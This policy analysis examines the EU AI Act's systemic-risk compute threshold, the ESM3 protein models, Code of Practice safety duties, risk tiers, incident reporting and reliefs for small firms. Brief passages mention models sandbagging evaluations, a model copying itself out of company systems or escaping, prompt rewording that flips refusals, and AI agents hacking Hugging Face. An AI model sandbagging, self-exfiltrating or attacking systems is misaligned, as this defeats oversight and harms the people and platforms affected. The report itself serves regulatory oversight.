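Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. This shows that a large rise in ability no longer requires a correspondingly large rise in training compute. It doesn't show that the Act's threshold missed any of these models, since they may all have exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Kaplan also described compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is a reason to keep monitoring it, though much of that research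 compute would not count towards any single model's total.

A growing number of unexceptional models exceed 10^25 FLOP as chips get cheaper and more companies can afford such a training run, so the threshold is becoming too low to single out frontier models. Efficiency gains also let developers reach abilities that once required 10^25 FLOP with much less compute, so the threshold is becoming too high to capture every model at a fixed level of danger. No single new number can correct both errors, because correcting the first requires raising the threshold and correcting the second requires lowering it.

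### Distillation and computation at run time

Developers can also produce a capable model with little training compute through distillation, in which a small model trains on the outputs of a larger, better one and picks up part of its ability. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the larger model does not count toward the small model's total.

Suppose a developer distils the 405-billion-parameter model into one with 30 billion parameters, using 10 trillion tokens that the larger model generates. Training the smaller model takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer keeps the generated text private, it must also count the compute used to generate that text, which is about two operations per parameter per token, or 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is then 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, although the smaller model depends on an earlier training run that used almost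 four times the threshold.

One possible answer, based on the guidelines, is that the small model counts as a later version of its parent and keeps the parent's classification. The European Commission interprets "model" broadly and treats what a provider does after its main training run as further development of the same model. It also names distillation as one of the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. The argument is weaker when a different company does the distilling, and that company may also have fewer safeguards.

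Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses at run time. A developer can let a finished model reason longer before it answers, or have it try many times and keep the best result. If a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 1% of attempts, and failed attempts cost little, 300 independent attempts give it about a 95% chance of finding at least one, with no change in its training compute. A well-funded attacker can therefore get far more out of a model than its position relative to the 10^25 FLOP threshold would suggest.

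Annex XIII suits this problem better because it covers autonomy, scalability and tools. But the Commission has to look at a model before it can apply those criteria, and the compute threshold largely determines which models it hears about.

### A model the threshold misses: ESM3

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user gives a model part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it fills in the rest. Medical researchers can use such tools to develop vaccines and treatments. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* considers how they might also help someone build a biological weapon.

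The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judges that ESM3 could plausibly make four of them easier. ESM3 could increase the danger without making any step certain to succeed. For example, if an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each step, the chance of completing all seven is about 0.8%. If a tool raises the chance to 70% for four of the steps, the chance of completing all seven rises to about 3%, nearly four times as high.

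The four steps rest on subjective judgments that no experiment supports, and materials and laboratory access remain difficult to obtain whatever software is used. Other researchers cited in the paper think current biological tools are unlikely to add to the real risk. ESM3 is best understood as a test of whether the Act would require anyone to examine such a model, since the provider of a systemic-risk model would have to investigate these questions.

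ESM3 comes in versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Only the smallest is free to download; users reach the others through a service that includes safety filters. The paper gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP as the training compute of the smallest version and concludes that even this one exceeds the 10^23 test tenfold. That figure cannot be right for the small model. With 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens that the paper reports, the formula gives

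6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

The figure of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP is almost certainly for the largest version of the model, which has 98 billion parameters. That version would reach it after between two and three passes through the training data, which is far more plausible than the about 165 passes the small model would need.

The correction makes the gap in the Act wider than it appears in the paper. The large version meets the compute part of the 10^23 test but does not produce human language. The small version fails both parts, with about a fifteenth of the required compute, and it is the one that anyone can copy and run without filters. If the provider had to reduce misuse, the obvious measure would be to restrict access, as it already does for the two larger versions. The duties would therefore make the most difference for the version furthest from the thresholds.

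Only a general-purpose model can be designated under Article 51, so the mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII does not by itself cover models built for biology. It could apply to a language model that also handles DNA. Whether ESM3 counts as general-purpose depends on whether designing proteins, predicting their structure and describing their function amount to "a wide range of distinct tasks". Recital 98 supports counting it as general-purpose, because it has more than a billion parameters, but Recital 99 supports a narrower reading, because its examples of flexible output are text, audio, images and video. The Commission's guidelines also exclude models trained specifically for physical systems. The narrower reading, which leaves ESM3 out, seems more natural because all of the model's tasks concern proteins.

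The paper proposes four remedies:

- The Commission could read "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3.
- It could drop or loosen the language condition in its guidelines.
- Parliament and Council could amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate a model that isn't general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, or the proposed Biotech Act.

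The first two are quick, but the Court of Justice could reject the Commission's interpretation. Amending the Act would take longer but would settle the matter. Export controls would not prevent misuse inside the EU.

### Whether to raise the threshold

Most of the political pressure concerns models above the threshold, not those below it, such as ESM3. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold, along with a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital laws.

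*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026, experts and governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were expected to cross it in the following months. The European Commission's edition of Article 51, which includes the July 2026 Omnibus amendments, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

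The Commission could change the threshold by delegated act, without a new law. Article 51 mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. But the Commission must adjust the threshold only when a change is "necessary", which leaves it room to decide when that is.

A serious argument for a higher threshold, separate from any wish to spare national companies, is that it would give the AI Office's small evaluation unit more time to test models near the frontier. If 40 models exceed the threshold and only eight are near the frontier, notifications and rebuttals for the other 32 will take time that the unit could have spent testing those eight. The providers of the 32 also bear duties designed for more advanced models.

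It is hard to say how much higher the threshold should be. At 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer cover the 405-billion-parameter model or, according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some at the frontier. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a threshold that misses those models would fail even by the Act's own definition. They would still legally have high-impact capabilities, but under the Commission's current guidelines their providers would no longer have to notify it.

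For someone concerned about catastrophe, raising the compute threshold is also a move in the wrong direction. As training gets more efficient, the threshold would have to fall to keep covering models with the same dangerous ability. But a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would cover a great many harmless models, and their providers would bear the cost of proving them harmless.

In Recital 111, the legislators call for benchmarks and other indicators to supplement the compute threshold, and allow the Commission to consider how a provider releases a model and how many people it may affect. The Commission could, for instance, raise the compute threshold and also cover any general-purpose model that scores above a fixed level on tests of weapons-related knowledge or hacking, whatever its training compute. This would cover a small, efficient model with dangerous abilities while leaving out a large one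 without them.

Such a trigger would lack some of compute's advantages. Providers would learn the result only after training, they would dispute the tests, and someone would have to pay for them. Compute could help limit these problems if the Commission required a cheap test from every provider above, say, 10^24 FLOP and a demanding one only from those whose models scored well. These tests would still not bring in ESM3 as long as the Act covers only general-purpose models.

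## What providers of systemic-risk models must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties, however capable the model is. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office and national authorities, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. The article doesn't require providers to make their models less dangerous.

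Article 55 does. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, from a non-profit that works on AI risk, gives four further duties for providers of systemic-risk models:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use;
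- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

The article doesn't specify which dangers to test for, how much risk may remain after mitigation, or whether a provider must withhold a model that is still dangerous. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, available on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, supplies most of that detail. Nine independent experts drafted the chapter, which contains ten commitments (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

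### Planning and training

Suppose a company decides on 10 January to train a 405-billion-parameter model and notifies the Commission on 24 January. If it has signed the Code, it has four weeks from the notification, until 21 February, to approve a Safety and Security Framework, its general plan for managing systemic risk. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

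In the Framework, the company explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will need at each level of danger, and who in the company is responsible. It also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest danger level any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. A company that expects to reach the next level in eight months, for example, can start building the safeguards now.

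Training starts in March. While it runs, the company carries out light, mostly automated tests at trigger points it has chosen itself. It might run them after each quarter of the planned training compute and when it first lets the model use a web browser. These tests don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. If a score jumps unexpectedly, the company has to look more closely or bring the full assessment forward. In any case, it must complete a full assessment before the model goes on the market.

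### Which risks the company must assess

The full assessment always covers four "specified" risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse;
- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure;
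- harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The company must also compile a longer list of risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material, and harm to the environment, public mental health and non-human welfare.

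The company has to assess a risk on this longer list further only if it finds that the risk is systemic, which means it meets every part of the Act's definition. Six other features help with the judgment, such as whether the harm would happen fast, whether it would be hard to reverse and whether a few people could cause it. A company could conclude that discrimination isn't specific to high-impact capabilities because its new model discriminates no more than older ones do. It could then drop discrimination from its assessment, but it can't drop loss of control in this way.

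### Scenarios and evaluations

For each risk, the company writes scenarios that trace how the model could lead to harm. In one, a biology graduate who knows roughly how to produce a pathogen but keeps failing in the laboratory might ask the model what went wrong. The scenario affects which test the company should use. If the decisive help is troubleshooting, a multiple-choice biology exam is poor evidence of the risk, whether the model passes or fails. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the published frameworks of 12 companies and found that only xAI had published a step-by-step path to harm of this kind, with five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon.

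The evaluations must be rigorous enough for others to reproduce and realistic enough to predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could with similar tools, and guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. They also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because they learn little about what a model can do when it refuses. According to the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

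Qualified independent outsiders must also test the model, unless the company searches early and can't find any. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* is about who should count as qualified and independent, and the AI Office has held a workshop on that question.

The Code leaves the choice of tests to the company. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) identifies this as a practical problem with the Act too, because the Act names broad risks but not the evaluations that give meaningful evidence about them. The project sorts existing benchmarks under the Code's four risks and runs each item three ways: as written, reworded with the same meaning, and as part of a longer task for an AI agent.

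Levy and Perl cite research in which trivial changes to a prompt made leading models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5% to 20% of the time. If a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests, and rewording reverses a tenth of its refusals and a tenth of its compliant answers, it will comply with 140 of the reworded requests instead of 50. An attacker can also keep trying different wordings until one works.

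The company uses all this to estimate the probability and severity of each risk. Under the Code, it can express these estimates as numbers, such as a percentage range for probability and a range in euros for damage, or in words like "moderate" or "unlikely".

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Measures 4.1 and 4.2 are the core of the chapter. Under Measure 4.1, the company must define measurable systemic risk tiers for each of the four specified risks. It must base the tiers on what the model can do, though it may add other measures such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. For other systemic risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers don't suit them. It must also justify why using its tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

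The Code contains no ready-made tiers, so the ones below are invented. The company recruits biology graduates with little laboratory experience and gives them a harmless task that requires some of the same skills as making a pathogen. Half can use only web search, and the other half can also use the model without its safeguards. The result is the difference between the two groups' success rates, in percentage points.

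| Tier | Difference in success rates | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 10 points | Training the model to refuse dangerous requests |
| 2 | 10 to under 30 points | Also filters on biology questions, account monitoring and protection of the model against theft by criminals |
| 3 | 30 points or more | Also detailed biology help only for vetted researchers, and much stronger protection against theft |

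In the test, 20% of the graduates succeed with web search alone and 47% succeed with the model. The difference of 27 percentage points puts the model in Tier 2.

The company must also apply a safety margin that accounts for errors in the tests, later improvements in the model's abilities and the chance that safeguards will fail. If it sets the margin at 5 points, it treats any result of 25 or more as Tier 3, so it needs the Tier 3 safeguards even though the model scored below 30.

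A five-point margin is probably too narrow for a small study. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 14 to 40 points, so the true figure could easily be in Tier 3. To narrow the interval to 5 points either side, the company would need about 630 people in each group. Alternatively, it could keep the small study and widen the margin to 13 points, treating every model that scores 17 or more as Tier 3. A company that chooses the smaller study to save money on testing should expect to spend more on safeguards.

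Under Measure 4.2, the company may continue developing, use or release the model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. If the Tier 3 safeguards aren't ready, or the company can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, it has to withhold the model or restrict access to it, add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. Article 55 doesn't explicitly contain this rule, so it is one of the Code's largest additions to the Act.

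The Code requires a company to always have a tier defined above the one its model has reached. If a later model scores 35 points and reaches Tier 3, the company must write a Tier 4. But the Code doesn't require any tier to be one at which the company would stop for good.

### Safeguards and security

The company can choose its safeguards. The Code's examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse harmful requests, and giving vetted users access first. These safeguards must withstand attempts to break them, for example by retraining the model or finding prompts that get round its refusals. The right choice also depends on how the model is released, since a filter on the company's servers doesn't protect a model that anyone can download.

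For security, the company must name the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include criminal and other non-state groups, which the Code describes as about ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on an attack. They must also include insiders, among which the Code counts a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. The chapter mentions hostile states only indirectly, as "other expected threat actors", so a company must plan for them if it expects attacks from them.

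The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. Thieves would gain little from stealing such a model. But the exemption also means that when one developer publishes a powerful model, the Code requires less protection for every other developer's weaker models.

### The report to the AI Office

The company must give the AI Office access to a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. In the report, the company justifies its decision to proceed and names the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It describes the model's risks with and without safeguards, and gives all relevant evaluation results with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The samples let officials check whether the company has interpreted its scores correctly. The company must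 also describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and attach any available reports from outside evaluators.

The company decides whether to release the model. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report first, though officials can review the decision afterwards. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the company has sent an interim version with its reasons for proceeding.

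That makes the company's internal organisation important. The Code separates four kinds of responsibility: overseeing how the company handles systemic risk, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. A company fulfils this measure if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk isn't also in charge of research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these rules, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and includes a detailed checklist for companies.

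### Monitoring and incidents

After release, the company must keep gathering evidence, for instance through user reports, bug bounties and searches of public forums. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who act responsibly, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

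The deadline for the initial report of an incident depends on the kind of harm and runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Deadline | Incident |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape |
| 10 days | Death of a person |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights |

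The reporting period starts as soon as the company reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. The company then has to send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Within each class of harm, the deadline doesn't depend on the number of victims, so one death and a thousand deaths both have a ten-day deadline. Outages probably have the shortest deadline because a fast warning can still protect other networks.

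An incident in the five-day class occurred in 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and how the companies have changed their practices.

### Where the work rises with the risk

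Recital (c) of the chapter sets the general rule that scrutiny, and especially the detail in documents and reports, should be proportionate to the systemic risk at each point in the model's life. Companies needn't repeat assessments that are still valid. Recital (a) adds that companies will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. A model that fails even basic chemistry questions may therefore need only a short chemical-weapons assessment.

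Under recital (g), the precautionary principle applies to risks where the scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, and companies should extrapolate from current trends when they identify risks. So a company that hasn't tested a model's biological abilities can't cite the lack of evidence as a reason for doing less.

The most concrete relief is for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The company compares a new model with a reference model that has already been through the full process and whose risks were acceptable. The new model qualifies for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

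- the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause that harm;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant state-of-the-art benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk;
- no known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, could be expected to raise the risk materially.

A small, cheap version of the 405-billion-parameter model might well qualify. If it did, the company would not need outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If the model qualified for every systemic risk the company had identified, the company would also be exempt from the six-monthly reports the Code requires for its most capable models. Those reports are also not required if the model hasn't changed or if the company will release a more capable one in less than a month.

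This is a sensible way to avoid testing the same danger twice, but it has two weaknesses. Any model released before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having been through the process, if the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The minor increases it allows could also add up. If each of ten successive models scores one point more than the last and then becomes the next reference, the tenth is ten points above the original. The conditions rule out a material increase in risk at each step, but the company might notice the total increase only if it compared the latest model with the original.

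The reliefs depend mainly on how dangerous the model is and how much the company already knows about it. Some other parts of the chapter depend on the company's size. For example, small firms may put less detail in their reports.

### Who has signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Several others on the list are much smaller and may have no systemic-risk model. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that xAI agreed in July 2025 to sign only the safety chapter. TechInformed reported that xAI accused the rest of the Code of "overreach" and that the early list contained no Chinese companies. The Commission's list still doesn't include DeepSeek or Alibaba.

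Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

Kaplan's objection is fair on the details, since Article 55 doesn't mention forecasts, a healthy risk culture or free access for outside researchers. It is weaker against the rule that bars releasing a model with unacceptable risk, because a duty to mitigate risk would mean little if a company could release the model however much risk remained. Meta, like any provider that doesn't sign the code of practice, still has to show the Commission how it complies with Article 55.

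Whether a company has signed is a poor guide to how careful it is. In the review by Stelling and colleagues, xAI's published framework scored 5% for its treatment of risks, the lowest of the 12 frameworks. Meta's scored 27% for analysing and evaluating risks, just behind the highest score, OpenAI's 28%.

### Companies set their own tiers

The main objection to the Code is that it sets no acceptable level of risk. In the invented example, the company started Tier 3 at 30 points. A competitor whose equally capable model also scored 27 could start Tier 3 at 50 and release the model with only the Tier 2 safeguards. Both companies would have measurable tiers, a safety margin and a tier their model had not reached. Each would have to justify its choice, but the Code gives the AI Office no figure to check that justification against.

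Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies' own criteria still partly define what counts as compliant or safe. A company makes a value judgment when it decides that it has tested enough, but nobody requires it to disclose the decision as a value judgment. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices to make them visible without dictating them. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, makes a related complaint that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and evaluation results.

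Tiers based on capability also leave out part of the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that such tiers use what a model can do as a stand-in for the probability and severity of harm. A 27-point gain is more dangerous if 10,000 people are looking for such help than if ten are. The Code requires a separate estimate of probability and severity, but a company can express it in words rather than numbers and doesn't have to build it into the tiers.

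The same paper criticises companies for judging "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to a baseline such as the models already on sale. If five companies in turn each release a model 10% riskier than the one before, the fifth is 61% riskier than the starting point (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61). According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses that let them take competitors' practices into account. Anthropic's allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection.

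Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company stated its acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. Some companies defined severity. xAI wrote of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither said how probable such an event would have to be to become unacceptable. What they wrote is compatible with accepting an annual chance of either one in 100 or one in a million for a disaster that kills 1,000 people, although the first means ten expected deaths a year and the second means 0.001.

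None of the 12 set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse either, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, also found that frameworks differ in how they define tiers, how often companies test, how large a buffer they leave, and whether the final step is to delete a model or pause work on it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which assesses companies against the Code's rules on responsibility, found no public safety framework for three of the companies.

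The low scores in these reviews suggest that companies left to define acceptable risk for themselves tend to define it vaguely. They don't prove that anyone is breaking the Act, because the reviews cover published documents and a company may do more, or less, than it has written down. Signatories must also give the AI Office an unredacted framework, which may be more specific than the public one. Mätzler reports that when the Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026, it asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about Article 55.

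The drafters never directly explain why the Code sets no numerical risk limit, but their recitals suggest the reason. Samwald and colleagues call finding the most effective safety methods "an evolving challenge", and they want companies to be free to use new methods that work at least as well. A limit such as one chance in a million a year would also invite risk hacking, and it would be hard to enforce while nobody can measure such a probability. Aviation has such limits, but its engineers have decades of data on how parts fail.

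That is a good argument against fixing a probability now, but a weaker one for letting every company choose its own tiers, because the AI Office could set a common standard without knowing any probabilities. For instance, it could publish one biology test and the score above which a company must have strong protection against theft. Like the companies' own tests, this one would be imperfect and need regular revision, but officials could compare results across companies.

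The Code gives the AI Office some leverage even without a common standard. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) describes it as a powerful incentive for measurably safer practices, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it a minimum standard that could influence expectations worldwide. Signatories have promised a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as going beyond what providers already accept as best practice. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A signatory near the median would have trouble explaining to the AI Office why its framework is state of the art.

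## Lighter duties for small firms and open-source models

The AI Act and the Code reduce some duties for smaller companies because these companies have fewer people to do the paperwork. The Act also reduces some duties for providers that publish their models openly, because publication already gives outsiders some of the information that the paperwork would contain. Neither reason implies that the models are less dangerous.

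### Which companies count as small

The Omnibus added two size classes to Article 3 of the Act: micro, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and the next class up, small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs). The Act refers to two Commission recommendations for the size limits. The SME limits below come from the European Commission's *SME definition*, and the SMC limits come from its *Definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025).

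| Class | Staff | Turnover | Balance sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Under 10 | Up to €2 million | Up to €2 million |
| Small | Under 50 | Up to €10 million | Up to €10 million |
| Medium-sized | Under 250 | Up to €50 million | Up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap | Under 750 | Up to €150 million | Up to €129 million |

To count as an SME, a company must meet the staff limit but only one of the two financial limits, as *CIRD91400*, a page in the manual of the British tax authority HMRC, explains. The same rule applies to SMCs, and Europalov's *Kommisjonsrekommandasjon (EU) 2025/1099 av 21. mai 2025 om definisjonen av små midcap-bedrifter* (2025) reproduces the Commission's reason that trading companies naturally have a higher turnover than manufacturers. But the rule also means that an AI laboratory with €400 million in the bank and almost no sales can still be an SME, because it meets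 the turnover limit.

Under the SMC definition, a company must also count all the staff of a parent that controls it, and a proportional share of the staff of any other company that owns 25% or more of it. If a business with 10,000 employees owns 30% of a 300-person laboratory, the laboratory counts as having 3,300 staff and is not an SMC. Venture capital funds are exempt from this rule unless they control the company. An SMC loses its status only after exceeding the limits for two accounting periods in a row.

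EUbusiness counts 25.85 million companies in Europe, of which 43,420 are large. About 38,000 of the large companies now become small mid-caps (SMCs), which leaves roughly 5,400, or 0.02% of all companies, that are neither SMEs nor SMCs. Few of the 25.85 million develop AI, but relief for SMEs and SMCs is clearly not a narrow exception.

The new class is meant to soften the sharp increase in obligations that a company faces when it outgrows SME status. In *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies*, the European Parliament says similar changes to other laws aim to avoid such "cliff-edge situations". Under the AI Act, some of that increase now comes at 750 employees instead of 250. For certain other laws, negotiators agreed in June 2026 on a limit of 1,000, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026).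 That higher limit does not automatically apply to the AI Act, because the Act refers to the Commission's recommendation instead.

### Reliefs for AI systems

Most of the relief measures in the Act are for providers of high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applications. The EU's Omnibus extended several of these measures.

| Relief | SMEs | SMCs |
|---|---|---|
| A simplified form for the technical documentation | Yes | Yes, since 2026 |
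| Quality management in proportion to the company's size | Yes | Yes |
| A simplified way to meet some quality-management requirements | Yes; only microenterprises before 2026 | No |
| Priority access to an EU-level sandbox | Yes | Yes |

A quality management system is the set of procedures a provider uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its product. The Commission must write guidelines on which parts small companies can simplify. SMEs with partner or linked enterprises can't use this simplification.

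A sandbox is a programme in which a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. Each member state must have at least one running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other states, and the AI Office may set up its own. That sandbox would cover only systems the Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying model and systems in very large platforms. Few small companies make such systems. The independent software company with a screening tool would have to use a national sandbox.

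The reliefs change how a small provider documents and organises its work more than what it must achieve. Article 17 still requires "the degree of rigour and the level of protection" needed for the system to comply with the Act. A 20-person company that makes a hiring tool may describe its bias tests on a shorter form, which outside assessors must accept, but it still has to run the tests. This matters to job applicants because a wrongful rejection harms them equally whatever the provider's size.

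The legislators also softened the AI literacy duty in 2026. They wrote in recital 8 that a strict duty to train staff burdened smaller enterprises in particular, but the change applies to companies of every size.

The Omnibus's recitals give no figures for compliance costs. In recital 6, the legislators wrote that SMCs face similar administrative challenges to SMEs. That may well be true, but without figures nobody can tell whether the reliefs are too large or too small. Useful figures would include how many working days the simplified form saves and how often it leaves out something an assessor needed.

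### Reliefs in the Code

The Code contains the reliefs for providers of systemic-risk models. Samwald and colleagues wrote in its recitals that SMEs and SMCs should have simpler ways to comply where proportionate, and the safety chapter gives these firms three concessions.

Small companies may put less detail in their Model Reports, but only "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". Their internal oversight may also be simpler. A larger company can meet the Code's measure on responsibilities by having a board committee oversee systemic risk, an executive without research or product duties monitor it, and an internal audit function check the work. In a smaller company, one board member can replace the committee, and the board can check the work itself from time to time. Small companies may also ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations before and after release.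 The Office "may" provide support or resources but is not required to.

None of the Code's concessions lets a small company accept more risk, use weaker safeguards or report incidents later than a large one.

The concession on oversight may still affect safety. For SMEs and SMCs, the Code requires only that at least one person in executive management be assigned to monitor risk. It doesn't repeat the bar on research or product duties, so a small company's head of research could apparently also be responsible for checking whether the research is too dangerous. Separating the two roles would add little burden, even in a company of 50 people, where the conflict of interest is just as real.

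### A company of 50 people above the threshold

Suppose a company with 50 employees has raised €400 million from venture capital funds, none of which controls it. Its headcount and €3 million in annual sales make it an SME, despite its large balance sheet. It trains the 405-billion-parameter model, using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At the speed in the Commission's hardware example, this takes about 21 million chip-hours. At €2 per chip-hour, the training run costs about €43 million.

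If the evaluations and reports cost another €2 million, they would add about 5% to the cost of training and use 0.5% of the money raised. That is a real but manageable burden. For a company that fine-tunes a small model and has €10 million in capital, the same €2 million would be a fifth of that capital. But such a company would not normally have the duties of a systemic-risk provider, because the compute threshold already exempts most companies that could not afford them.

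The company may find it harder to get qualified evaluators than money. Under the Code, evaluators should have qualifications such as a doctorate relevant to the risk or three years' work in the field, and a team of four would be 8% of the company's staff. Outside evaluators could do some of the work, and the Code encourages companies to share testing methods and infrastructure. If the company finds no qualified outsiders, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, just as a larger company must.

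The concessions are scaled to firm size, but headcount and turnover are poor measures of it because they reveal little about a company that spends €43 million on chips. The phrase "to the extent necessary" gives the AI Office a good argument for demanding a full report anyway, since a company with €400 million could hire someone to write it. Mougan and colleagues would likewise let a regulator consider how far a provider caused its own constraints.

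A small company's model could help an amateur make a pathogen as much as an identical model from a company with 5,000 employees could. The Code mostly reflects this by requiring the same safeguards from both. It tolerates more risk from the small company only indirectly, by accepting a less detailed report and less independent oversight, both of which make mistakes harder to notice.

### How much should size matter?

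The case for relief is strongest where costs are fixed. If a safety assessment costs €1 million whatever the company's size, it takes 10% of revenue at a company with sales of €10 million and 0.01% at one with sales of €10 billion. Heavy fixed costs could therefore drive out small competitors and leave fewer companies in control of advanced AI. The Code lists concentration of power as a risk to consider, so there can be a safety argument for relieving small firms as well as an economic one.

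But this argument supports helping small companies pay for the assessment rather than letting them do less of it. If the AI Office lent a small company two evaluators and a test laboratory, the company would save money and the public would lose no protection. A less detailed report also saves money, but it leaves officials knowing less about the model. The Code offers both kinds of relief, but it doesn't guarantee the help with assessment.

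The balance is somewhat different for high-risk systems. Many small providers sell screening tools or grading software, and they don't have €400 million. If a tool has only 200 users, a shorter form seems reasonable because the tool can do only limited total harm. But headcount is only a rough guide to potential harm here too, since a company of 15 people could sell its tool to a platform that handles five million applications a year.

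### Which duties fall away for open models

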